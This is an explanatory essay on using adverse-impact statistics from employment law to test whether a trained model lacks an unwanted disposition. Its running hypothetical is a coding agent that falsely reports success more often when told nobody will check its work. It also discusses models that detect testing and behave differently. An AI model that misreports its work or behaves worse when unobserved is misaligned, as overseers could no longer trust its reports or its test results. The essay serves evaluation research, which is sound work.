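# Showing that a trained model lacks an unwanted disposition, with methods from adverse impact testing

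## What it means for a model to lack a disposition, and why employment testing faced a similar question

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have ever occurred. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it. The condition that produces the behavior is called the disposition's trigger, which for the glass is a knock.

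AI models acquire dispositions through training. The developers of a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text) adjust billions of numbers until its output on training examples looks right, rather than specifying its behavior directly. Those numbers also determine what the model does in situations that training never covered. Some of the resulting dispositions are welcome, such as a tendency to refuse to help build a bomb, but a model might also tend to deceive the people it works for, sabotage certain tasks, or give some users worse service than others. A developer's claim that a model lacks an unwanted tendency is hard to prove because it is a claim of absence.

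Suppose an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, does 2,000 programming jobs. In 1,000 of them, the instructions mention that someone will check the work, and the agent falsely reports success 4 times. In the other 1,000, the instructions mention that nobody will check, and it falsely reports success 12 times. The unwanted disposition is false reporting, and the suspected trigger is the absence of a check. It is hard to tell by eye whether the difference between 4 and 12 is real or due to chance. If both counts had been zero, it would be just as hard to tell how strongly they supported the claim that the agent lacks the disposition.

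### Three claims that sound alike

"We found no sabotage" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that nobody saw the behavior. For example, the developer ran the model 200 times, and the grader (the person or model that labels each output) flagged none of the outputs. This claim covers only those 200 runs, and it is true if the grader labeled them correctly.

A stronger claim is that the behavior occurs less often than a stated rate, say one run in 1,000 on programming jobs of a given kind. This claim also covers runs that nobody has made, so supporting it requires statistics and tested jobs that resemble the untested ones.

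The boldest claim is that the model has no such tendency under any conditions, including ones that have never arisen. Taken literally, this is probably false of every language model. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw. In the ordinary setup every candidate has some weight, so almost any text has some probability, however small. A more defensible claim is that no condition within a stated range pushes the rate of the behavior above a stated level. This is a claim about rates under many conditions at once, and someone has to think of those conditions.

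People can easily move from the first claim to the last because a clean test is some evidence for all of them. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the test was to detect the disposition if it were present. Suppose the agent reports falsely in 4 runs per 1,000. The chance that 200 runs contain no false report is 0.996 to the power of 200, or about 45 percent. If the disposition is absent, a clean result is certain. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the agent had this disposition should therefore lower that to about 31 percent after a clean result, which is still far too high to rule the disposition out.

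If the grader catches only half of the false reports, the chance of a clean result rises to about 67 percent. If the trigger never occurs in the test, the chance is 100 percent. An agent that misreports only when it expects no check will pass every run in which it expects one, whether the test has 200 runs or 200,000.

### Adverse impact

Employers have faced a version of this problem for half a century. An employer who says that its written exam does not disadvantage women or Black applicants is also claiming that something is absent, and lawyers and statisticians have disputed what figures would support or refute that claim. No published work appears to apply their whole method to AI models. The argument for doing so therefore draws on two separate literatures, and any step found in neither is an inference.

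The central concept is adverse impact, which courts usually call "disparate impact". It means a substantially lower rate of selection for one group than for another, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* brought the concept into American law in 1971. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, a critic of the doctrine, describes the case in detail. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Title VII, the employment part of the Civil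 Rights Act of 1964, also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

After that holding, a case could depend on a policy's consequences, so somebody had to decide which numbers counted as a consequence. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their official overview in the Federal Register (1978) gives the basic principle that a policy with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The Guidelines also supplied a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact, called the four-fifths rule, and standards for validation, which means showing that a test relates to the job.

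Raw disparities soon stopped being enough to support a claim. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court held that those totals did not establish a case and required the workers to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the decision on the burden of proof but kept the requirement to identify the practice.

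A disparate impact case now has three stages, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

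The disparity stage carries over to models most directly, as the question of whether a model makes false reports more often when nobody will check. Job-relatedness carries over in some cases. A model that refuses more requests from users who say they are twelve years old shows a disparity with a decent justification, but it is hard to imagine a justification for misreporting unchecked work. The search for alternatives also has a counterpart, since a developer can often train the model differently or restrict what it is allowed to do. But both of these later stages require first establishing whether a disparity exists.

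### The statistics, on forty applicants

Suppose an employer gives an exam to 40 people and hires those who pass.

| | Applicants | Hired | Not hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Group B | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The gap is 20 percentage points, which looks bad. The standard test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that group membership has nothing to do with who passes. If someone shuffles 40 cards, 16 of them marked "hired", and deals them into two piles of 20, one pile will hold at least four more marked cards than the other, as group A does here, about 33 percent of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the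 p-value is below 5 percent, so this one is not.

A test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding of difference where none exists, and the 5 percent convention limits false alarms to one in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. A missed effect is a failure to detect a real difference. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true pass rates are 50 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, the card-shuffling test with 20 applicants from each group has a power of about 16 percent, so it would miss the difference roughly five times in six.

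So an employer who reports "no statistically significant disparity" on these figures is correct but has shown almost nothing about whether the exam is fair. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference in selection rates, built by a method that captures the true difference in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 percent. Here the usual large-sample formula gives an interval from about 10 percentage points in favor of group B to about 50 in favor of group A, so the data are compatible with a fair exam and with a very unfair one. With ten times as many applicants and the same two selection rates, the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points in favor of group A, and the p-value drops below one in 10,000.

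The strength of the evidence from the 200 clean runs also depends on power. If the agent misreports 4 times per 1,000 runs, a 200-run test has a 45 percent chance of finding no misreports, so its power against that rate is 55 percent. Low power weakens both the developer's "we saw nothing" and the employer's "nothing significant", and making the test more likely to detect the problem strengthens both.

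### Where the Guidelines stand

The Uniform Guidelines may not last the decade. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. The Office reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. It points to New Haven, where the fire department had to either promote based on an exam that white firefighters had passed at higher rates, and risk a lawsuit, or throw out the results because of race. In the Office's view, a disparity should count only where it supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

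A group of former EEOC leaders disputed the opinion on 1 July, calling it "legally flawed", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*. Another firm, Constangy, notes in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* that the opinion does not change existing law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it.

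Federal agencies have begun withdrawing the Guidelines anyway. An interim rule from OPM, the government's personnel office, removes references to them from federal hiring regulations but still requires selection practices to relate to the job. It took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. On 16 October the White House received two more rules for review, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department, each of which would rescind the Guidelines. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's public list of rules under review, showed both as pending, with its newest entries dated 21 October. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027, but neither that report nor the government's list confirms that the commission met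 the November date. California's own rules, by contrast, have included both disparate impact and the Guidelines since October 2025, and DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts it among four states with recent laws of this kind.

Ten hires out of 20 against six out of 20 has the same p-value under either reading of Title VII. The readings differ on whether a disparity is a wrong in itself or only a clue to a hidden motive. A similar question arises for the agent. Its 12 false reports are bad because someone may rely on them. The gap between 12 and 4, if real, is also a clue that the agent behaves worse when it expects no check, which would be worrying even if every report were harmless.

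### How far the analogy goes

Model evaluation and employment testing are most alike in the form of the problem. People in both fields compare two rates, argue about how large a gap has to be before it matters, and often have few events to go on. The agent's 2,000 runs contain only 16 false reports, and a small firm may hire only 16 people in a year.

Adverse impact is purely a comparison between groups, so an exam that fails everyone equally has none. Similarly, a model that sabotages one task in fifty whether or not anyone is watching shows no disparity, but nobody should deploy it. For deception and sabotage, the rate matters as well as the difference between watched and unwatched behavior, and the employment literature is less helpful on the rate.

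In other respects the developer is much better off. An employer cannot repeat last year's hiring round with ten thousand new applicants, but a developer can rerun a model with cost as the main limit. The developer can also give the model the same job twice with one sentence changed, and so isolate the cause of a gap, which the cannery workers in *Wards Cove* could not do. However, a disposition may depend on the job, so running one job a thousand times is no substitute for testing many different jobs.

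The other big difference is that a language model may be able to tell when it is being tested. A written exam is the same whether or not a statistician later audits the results, but a model's instructions and surroundings may contain signs that the task is a test. If the model recognizes them, it may behave differently, and then extra runs only measure more precisely how it behaves when it is being tested.

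## Stating the claim: which behavior, in which situations, compared with what

Before testing whether its agent makes false reports, a developer has to decide what counts as a false report, which jobs to sample, what to compare the result with, and whether to count messages, runs or users. These decisions can change the answer more than any choice of statistical test.

### From a sentence to a count

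Defining a false report as any claim that a job is finished when it isn't would include honest mistakes. Suppose an agent runs the wrong test file, gets a pass, and reports that the code works. The report is false, but few people would call it deception. A labeling rule has to settle such cases in advance, using only what the grader can see. One workable rule is to count a run as containing a false report if the agent's last message states that the tests passed and the log shows that they failed or never ran. This rule doesn't depend on intention, so it will include some honest mistakes. It also misses an agent that writes "this should now work" about code it never tried.

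Published rules leave similar room for disagreement. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 language models refused requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a license that a competitor holds. They counted a response as a refusal if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal. This included responses that failed to engage with the request, but not partial help after a reluctant opening. When three people applied this rule to the same 60 responses, all three agreed on only 72 percent of them. The researchers' main grader, a language model, classified 16 percent of one set of 2,880 responses as refusals, while a second model classified 12 percent of the same set as refusals.

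The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose the agent makes a false report in 12 of every 1,000 runs, and each run contains 30 messages. That is 1.2 percent of runs but only 0.04 percent of messages. If every user does 100 runs, and each run carries the same independent risk, about 70 percent of users will get at least one false report. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures. The run is probably the best unit here, because the agent makes one final report per run and somebody then acts on it.

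The situations also need to be defined, because "programming jobs" might mean what customers bring on an ordinary day, perhaps reconstructed by replaying real conversations, or jobs that a researcher wrote to tempt the agent into lying. The tempting jobs are more likely to bring out a disposition to lie, but the rate of lying on them doesn't show how often customers will encounter it.

### *Hazelwood* and the choice of pool

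The comparison mattered most in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of deliberately discriminating against Black teachers. An adverse impact claim would use the same arithmetic. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 new teachers, 15 of them Black.

The government compared those 15 with all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, 15.4 percent of whom were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 percent.

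If a district picks 405 teachers at random from a pool that is 15.4 percent Black, it will hire about 62 Black teachers on average. The usual measure of chance variation in that count is the standard deviation, here the square root of 405 × 0.154 × 0.846, or about 7.3. If the district hires fewer than 62, dividing the shortfall by the standard deviation shows how surprising it is.

| Pool | Share Black | Expected hires | Actual hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
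|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The opinion gives these results as "more than six" and "less than two" standard deviations, and the Court treated a gap of more than two or three as hard to attribute to chance. So whether the same 15 hires looked suspect depended largely on which pool they were compared with.

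The Court sent the case back to the trial court to determine the right comparison pool. Its questions included whether the city's hiring policy was already in force at the time of the census, how many teachers that policy had drawn away from Hazelwood, and how many of the city's Black teachers would rather have worked in districts like Hazelwood. No significance test can answer those questions. The Court also thought the right figure might lie somewhere between the two. Most figures in that range would have counted against the district, since the shortfall exceeds two standard deviations once the pool is about 6.1 percent Black.

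The choice of which teachers to count also mattered. In the first of the two years, 16 of the district's 1,107 teachers were Black, about six standard deviations below the number expected even from the 5.7 percent pool. But Title VII had covered public employers only since March 1972, and the district had hired many of those teachers earlier, so the U.S. Supreme Court wanted the lower courts to look at new hires. The trial court had compared the teachers with the district's pupils, about 2 percent of whom were Black, and saw no problem. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because the relevant population was people qualified to teach.

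The actual applicants might have made a better pool than any of these, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many of them were Black. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Eissenstat (2016) notes that plaintiffs usually rely on applicant data because figures for the wider labor market are hard to get. He adds that a small set of applicants can hide discrimination, while a very large one can make a trivial gap look important. An employer's conduct also affects who applies. Hazelwood, for example, had recruited almost entirely at mostly white colleges. Logs of an agent's real jobs may have the same flaw if users stop giving it the kinds of work it does badly.

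Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the district should lose with either pool. Even against 5.7 percent, it had hired 15 Black teachers where chance would have given about 23. He hesitated to call that gap proof of discrimination by itself, but said it could not possibly count in the district's favor. He seems right, and the same applies to a developer. A gap in the wrong direction between watched and unwatched runs doesn't count in the developer's favor just because it is too small to be significant.

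A developer usually chooses its own comparison. Twelve false reports per 1,000 runs would look good beside an older model's 30, but bad beside the same agent's 4 when it expects its reports to be checked. In *Hazelwood*, two opposing parties argued before a judge over which labor pool to use for comparison. A developer who picks the comparison after seeing the results has no such opponent, which is a good reason to fix the comparison in writing beforehand.

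### A good total and a bad step

Even with a sensible comparison, an overall figure can hide a problem. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first step in choosing permanent supervisors. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 percent). The state then chose among those who had passed, looking at past performance, recommendations and seniority, and tried to include a significant number of minority supervisors. Overall, it promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23 percent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14 percent).

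The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years before failing the exam disagreed. Justice Brennan, writing for a majority of five, sided with the employees, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that an employer cannot make up for shutting one person out with an unjustified exam by promoting somebody else. Justice Powell replied for the four dissenters that the employees had used group figures to make their case, so the state should be free to answer with them.

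The closest parallel in AI is a model whose output passes through a filter. Suppose the agent makes 12 false reports per 1,000 runs, and a separate program compares each report with the log and blocks 11 of them. The developer can fairly claim that the whole system rarely delivers a false report, but not that the agent lacks the tendency. The difference will matter as soon as someone uses the agent without the filter. Brennan's reason doesn't carry over, because runs of a program have no right to equal treatment. Powell's position is stronger here than it was in court, because the overall rate is the right number for a customer who will only ever use the agent with the filter.

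An average over many situations can similarly hide a high rate in one of them. Suppose an agent reports falsely in 1 run per 1,000 on most jobs but in 1 run out of 5 when it moves a database to a new system, and such moves make up 1 percent of its runs. Its overall rate is about 3 per 1,000, which sounds fine but greatly understates the risk for people moving databases.

### How pooling creates and hides differences

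An average can also show a difference in the wrong direction. In Simpson's paradox, an association between two things appears, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments.

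| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Men had a much higher admission rate overall, but women had the higher rate in four of the six departments and trailed by only three or four percentage points in the other two. The overall gap arose because about half of the men but only 7 percent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates for men and women, 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women would have been admitted.

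Pooling can just as easily make a real difference vanish. Suppose the developer of the agent skips the experiment and looks through logs from ordinary use. Customers tend to check hard jobs and wave easy ones through, so the logs might look like this invented set:

| | Check expected | No check expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard jobs | 8 false reports in 800 runs (1%) | 4 in 200 (2%) |
| Easy jobs | 0 in 200 (0%) | 4 in 800 (0.5%) |
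| All jobs | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |

The totals are identical, although the agent does worse on both kinds of job when there is no check. The developer could report in good faith that checking makes no difference.

Using the same mix of jobs in both conditions prevents a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that a reversal is impossible if the grouping is unrelated to the condition, which here means that hard jobs make up the same share of checked and unchecked runs. Running every job under both conditions balances difficulty and every other feature of the jobs, including unrecorded ones. An equal mix does not prevent dilution, though. If the unwanted behavior occurs only in database jobs, an average over all jobs will still understate it.

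Splitting the data more finely can also mislead. Between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, while the average fell within every band of high school grades. The averages within bands fell because schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students in each band moved up to the next one and lowered the average of the band they left. Similarly, if the agent tends to skip the tests when it expects no check, comparing only the runs in which it did run them would remove much of the effect that the developer is looking for. It is safe to split by features fixed before the run started, such as the type of job, but risky to split by anything the agent did afterwards.

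### The same request under two conditions

Martorell and colleagues tested models with matched requests. In one version, the user might be American and the person who stands to lose power Chinese, and in the other their nationalities are swapped. In another pair, the same request comes from a human in one version and an AI agent in the other. Each model answered each version once.

In most pairs, the model refuses both versions or helps with both. Only the pairs in which its answer changes are informative about bias. Let *b* be the number of requests that the model refuses only in the condition under test, and *c* the number that it refuses only in the reference condition. The signed measure of bias, (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), is +1 if every change is toward refusal, −1 if every change is toward helping, and 0 if the changes balance.

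Averaging this measure over several models can hide opposite biases. Suppose one model refuses 30 requests only when an American would lose power and 10 only when a Chinese person would, for a score of +0.5. A second model does the opposite and scores −0.5. The average is zero, even though neither model is even-handed.

The researchers therefore also use an unsigned measure, which drops the minus sign before averaging and gives 0.5 for this pair. But an unsigned score can only err upward. If a perfectly fair model's answer changes on just four requests, the changes will split unevenly five times in eight, and the model's unsigned score will average 0.375 by luck alone. With 40 changes, luck contributes about 0.13. The researchers subtract the amount expected from luck, so the two invented models would score about 0.37 rather than 0.5.

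The two measures can give quite different results for the same models. When the researchers swapped the American and Chinese sides, average refusal rates moved by at most 1.7 percentage points, but on requests that shift power, the unsigned measure exceeded its chance level by 0.14. This excess was close to zero when they swapped two neutral countries, and they detected none on control requests, which models often refuse for other reasons but which shift nobody's power. Average refusal rates across eight languages also stayed within 5 points of each other, while individual models favored some languages by more than chance would explain, and the favored languages differed between models.

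With AI agents, the models' answers changed mostly in one direction, so the signed measure was enough. When a model's answer to a power-shifting request changed, it changed toward refusing the agent 71 to 76 percent of the time. Models also refused agents more often on the control requests, though by a smaller margin, so part of the effect is a general tendency to refuse agents and only the rest is related to power.

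A reassuring average over the industry is therefore weak evidence about any one model. An average over one model's jobs probably calls for the same caution. When its work isn't checked, an agent could be less honest on some kinds of job and more honest on others, so its signed score over all jobs could be near zero.

### The false-report test in full

The test of the agent can follow the same plan. The developer draws 1,000 programming jobs and has the agent do each one twice, starting fresh each time. The two sets of instructions differ only in one sentence, which says either that a reviewer will check the work or that nobody will. A grader who doesn't know which sentence the agent received compares each final message with the log. As before, the agent makes 4 false reports when told its work will be checked and 12 when told it won't be. If no job produced a false report both times, *b*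 is 12, *c* is 4, and the signed measure is 0.5.

The developer can now replace the vague claim that the agent doesn't lie about its work with one that can be tested by counting. The new claim is that, on jobs drawn from a named source, the share of runs with a false report, as defined by the written rule, is at most a stated amount higher when the instructions say there will be no check than when they promise one.

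A difference suits this kind of claim because it measures how much the suspected trigger changes the agent's behavior. It also deals with honest mistakes, which were a problem for the labeling rule earlier. An agent should misread a test log about as often whether or not a reviewer is waiting. If so, mistakes add equally to both counts and cancel when the developer subtracts one from the other, leaving the part that depends on the check.

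Grader errors mostly cancel too. If the true rate is *p*, and the grader catches a share *s* of real false reports and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean runs, the measured rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Subtracting one condition from the other leaves (*s* − *f*) times the true difference. A grader that catches 90 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs would turn true rates of 4 and 12 per 1,000 into about 14 and 21, but the difference would shrink only from 8 to about 7. *PowerBench* offers some evidence of this. Changing the grader moved the level of refusals by several points, but the difference between conditions kept the same direction in 71 of 75 comparisons.

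All this assumes that the grader errs equally often in both conditions. A grader who sees the words "nobody will check" may read the log more suspiciously, so the grader should not see them.

The exact wording of the single sentence might affect the agent for reasons unrelated to checking, so the developer should try several wordings. The developer could also compare two paraphrases of the same promise to check, as a counterpart to the neutral countries in *PowerBench*. If the agent's behavior differs as much between the paraphrases as between the two conditions, the gap between 4 and 12 is not about checking. A third version that doesn't mention checking would help show whether the promise of a check improves the agent's behavior or the absence of one makes it worse.

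### When an absolute rate is the better claim

A behavior can be common and still show no difference between the two conditions, so when the harm is the same whatever triggered it, people need to know the rate itself. At 12 false reports per 1,000 jobs, a company that gives the agent 100,000 unchecked jobs a month should expect about 1,200 false reports, and it can't calculate that from a difference of 8 per 1,000. Some behaviors also have no sensible reference condition. A model that gives out instructions for making a nerve agent is unacceptable even if it does so equally often for everyone.

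Absolute rates are harder to measure, however, because the grader's mistakes no longer cancel and the jobs have to resemble real use, since a different mix of jobs will produce a different rate. The developer also has to decide which condition the rate describes. Pooling all 2,000 runs gives 8 false reports per 1,000, but that figure depends on the developer's choice to run half of them without a check. If it had run nine checked jobs for every unchecked one, the pooled rate would have been 4.8 per 1,000 for the same agent. The rate of 12 per 1,000 in the unchecked condition does not depend on that choice, so it is the safer number to publish.

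## Comparing two rates with the four-fifths rule

A developer with two rates, such as 4 and 12 false reports per 1,000 runs, needs a way to decide whether the gap is big enough to worry about. The simplest method in employment testing is the four-fifths rule, which requires one division and no statistics. The agent passes easily under this rule if the developer counts honest reports, but fails badly if the developer counts false ones.

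### The wording and its exceptions

The four-fifths rule, in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, compares each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. If a group's rate is "less than four-fifths" of the highest rate, the EEOC (1978) and the other federal enforcement agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. If it is more than four-fifths, they generally will not.

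In the forty-person exam described earlier, dividing group B's 30 percent pass rate by group A's 50 percent gives an impact ratio of 0.6. This is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact. Two more passes in group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8, which meets the four-fifths threshold.

Under Section 4D, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group more than another. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if the difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in unusual applicants. The forty-person exam, with its p-value of 33 percent, would probably qualify for the small-numbers exception.

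If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may also look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records and has fewer workers from some group than one would expect from the labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. A similar presumption would be appropriate for a developer that keeps no logs of what its agent does.

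### A screen for enforcement

The threshold came from a technical advisory committee on testing that California's fair employment agency set up in the early 1970s. According to Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, the committee suggested a simple ratio because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people enforcing the rules. The EEOC later put the ratio into the Guidelines without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave.

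Under the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule was used to decide which employers deserved a closer look. Validating an employment test is technical and expensive, and the Guidelines did not require it of employers whose procedures had no adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" for finding serious discrepancies and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints. Courts have mostly treated it the same way. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, for example, a ratio above 0.8 did not absolve the employer.

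A crude screen like the four-fifths rule is tolerable if somebody investigates afterwards. An employer that fails it by chance can then explain the result, though this takes some effort. The screen is less tolerable when a developer publishes a ratio above 0.8 as proof that its model is fair, because no further investigation follows.

### Small numbers

The ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim imagine one firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead.

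An early critic, Greenberg (1979), calculated in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* that the rule would often give the wrong answer, failing many fair procedures and passing many unfair ones. Suppose that 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of another would pass an exam in the long run, a true ratio of 0.7. With 50 applicants from each group, the observed ratio will still be 0.8 or higher roughly three times in ten.

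Greenberg's calculations covered up to ten groups. Extra groups make false alarms more likely because the rule compares the lowest rate with the highest. If two groups of 100 people both have a true pass rate of 50 percent, their observed rates will differ by about 6 percentage points on average by chance, which gives a ratio near 0.9. With five such groups, the highest and lowest observed rates differ by about 12 points on average, and the ratio is typically just under 0.8. A developer who tries ten wordings of an instruction and compares the agent's best result with its worst will have the same problem.

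*Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Boardman, 1979) assumes that the employer decides in advance how many people to select, which makes it possible to calculate the error rates exactly. Suppose an employer picks 20 people out of 200 by a fair lottery, and 24 of the 200 belong to a minority group. On average, the lottery will pick 2.4 people from the minority. The employer passes only if it picks exactly two, which gives a ratio of 0.81. If it picks one or none, which happens about 27 percent of the time, the employer fails. If it picks three or more, the majority's selection rate drops below four-fifths of the minority's, and the employer fails in the other direction.

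Roth and colleagues simulated a more realistic process, in which applicants had to clear two hurdles. They drew both groups' scores from the same distribution, so every sign of adverse impact was a false alarm. The pools had 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants, and the minority share varied. When there were 200 applicants, 12 percent from the minority, and the selection rate was 10 or 30 percent, the rule gave a false alarm 10 to 35 percent of the time. False alarms were especially common with 200 to 400 applicants and fewer than 50 hires.

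Roth and colleagues report that many of the false alarms disappeared when they counted an alarm only if the difference was also statistically significant. But in a small sample, requiring significance can also eliminate true alarms. In the lottery, chance alone produces no minority hires about 7 percent of the time. That result therefore isn't significant at the 5 percent level, and an employer that deliberately rejected all 24 minority applicants would pass the combined test.

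A simpler safeguard is to recalculate the ratio of the two hiring rates as if the employer had hired one more person from the minority and one fewer from the majority. In the lottery, the rule would then no longer flag a result of one minority hire, and the rate of false alarms about adverse impact on the minority would fall from 27 to 7 percent. The rule would still flag the employer that hired none of the 24.

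In a second simulation, Roth and colleagues gave the groups different score distributions, based on published research. Employers using a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the rule about 75 percent of the time. These failures mostly reflected the difference the researchers had built in. However, a low ratio doesn't show whether such a difference comes from an unfair test or from something the job requires.

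### Hires or rejections

Even with enough data to solve the problem of small numbers, the ratio means different things at different selection rates. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 percent and 73 percent. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although hiring Black applicants at the white rate would mean only 5 more hires per 1,000 Black applicants. The second passes with 0.81, although the same change would mean 170 more. The rule allows a gap of 18 percentage points when the highest rate is 90 percent, but only 0.4 points when it is 2 percent.

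The result can also change if the opposite outcome is counted. Suppose a company lays off 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. The retention rates are 80 and 90 percent, a ratio of 0.89, which passes. But the ratio of the layoff rates is 0.5, which fails. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) notes more generally that swapping "yes" and "no" produces a different measure, so somebody has to decide which outcome is the good one.

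| Case | Good outcomes | Ratio | Bad outcomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 80% and 90% | 0.89 | 20% and 10% | 0.50 |
| Selective employer | 1.5% and 2% | 0.75 | 98.5% and 98% | 0.99 |
| Less selective employer | 73% and 90% | 0.81 | 27% and 10% | 0.37 |
| Agent's reports | 98.8% and 99.6% | 0.99 | 1.2% and 0.4% | 0.33 |

In every row, the result reverses depending on which rate is compared. The Guidelines specify selection rates for hiring, but a developer who applies the rule to a model has no such instruction. The developer will be tempted to report the agent's 0.99.

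### Why rare failures almost always pass

That 0.99 is nearly worthless as evidence. Let *p* be the failure rate in the worse condition and *q* the rate in the better one, so the ratio of success rates is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Since the denominator is at most 1, the ratio is at least 1 − *p*. So if the agent fails no more than 20 percent of the time in the worse condition, the ratio cannot fall below 0.8, however well the agent does in the other. If the agent makes 4 false reports in 1,000 checked runs, it could make 203 in 1,000 unchecked runs, about fifty times as many, and still pass.

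Counting false reports instead makes the rule far too easy to fail. Suppose that checking has no effect on the agent, which makes 16 false reports over the 2,000 runs. Each report is equally likely to fall in either condition. An even split of 8 and 8 passes, but 7 and 9 gives a ratio of 0.78 and fails. Since an even split occurs only about 20 percent of the time, an agent that behaves identically in both conditions would fail about four times in five. The ratio would be much more stable with thousands of false reports, but collecting that many at this agent's rate would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

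The threefold difference between 4 and 12 is still worth reporting because it describes how strongly the agent's behavior may depend on the check, but the counts are too small to apply a cutoff of 0.8.

### The rule in software

Computer scientists adopted the rule to measure whether a program treats groups fairly. Watkins and colleagues examine a definition from 2015, under which a data set has "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of good outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. This definition covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not just hiring. It also treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, whereas under section 4D certain agencies would treat it as evidence.

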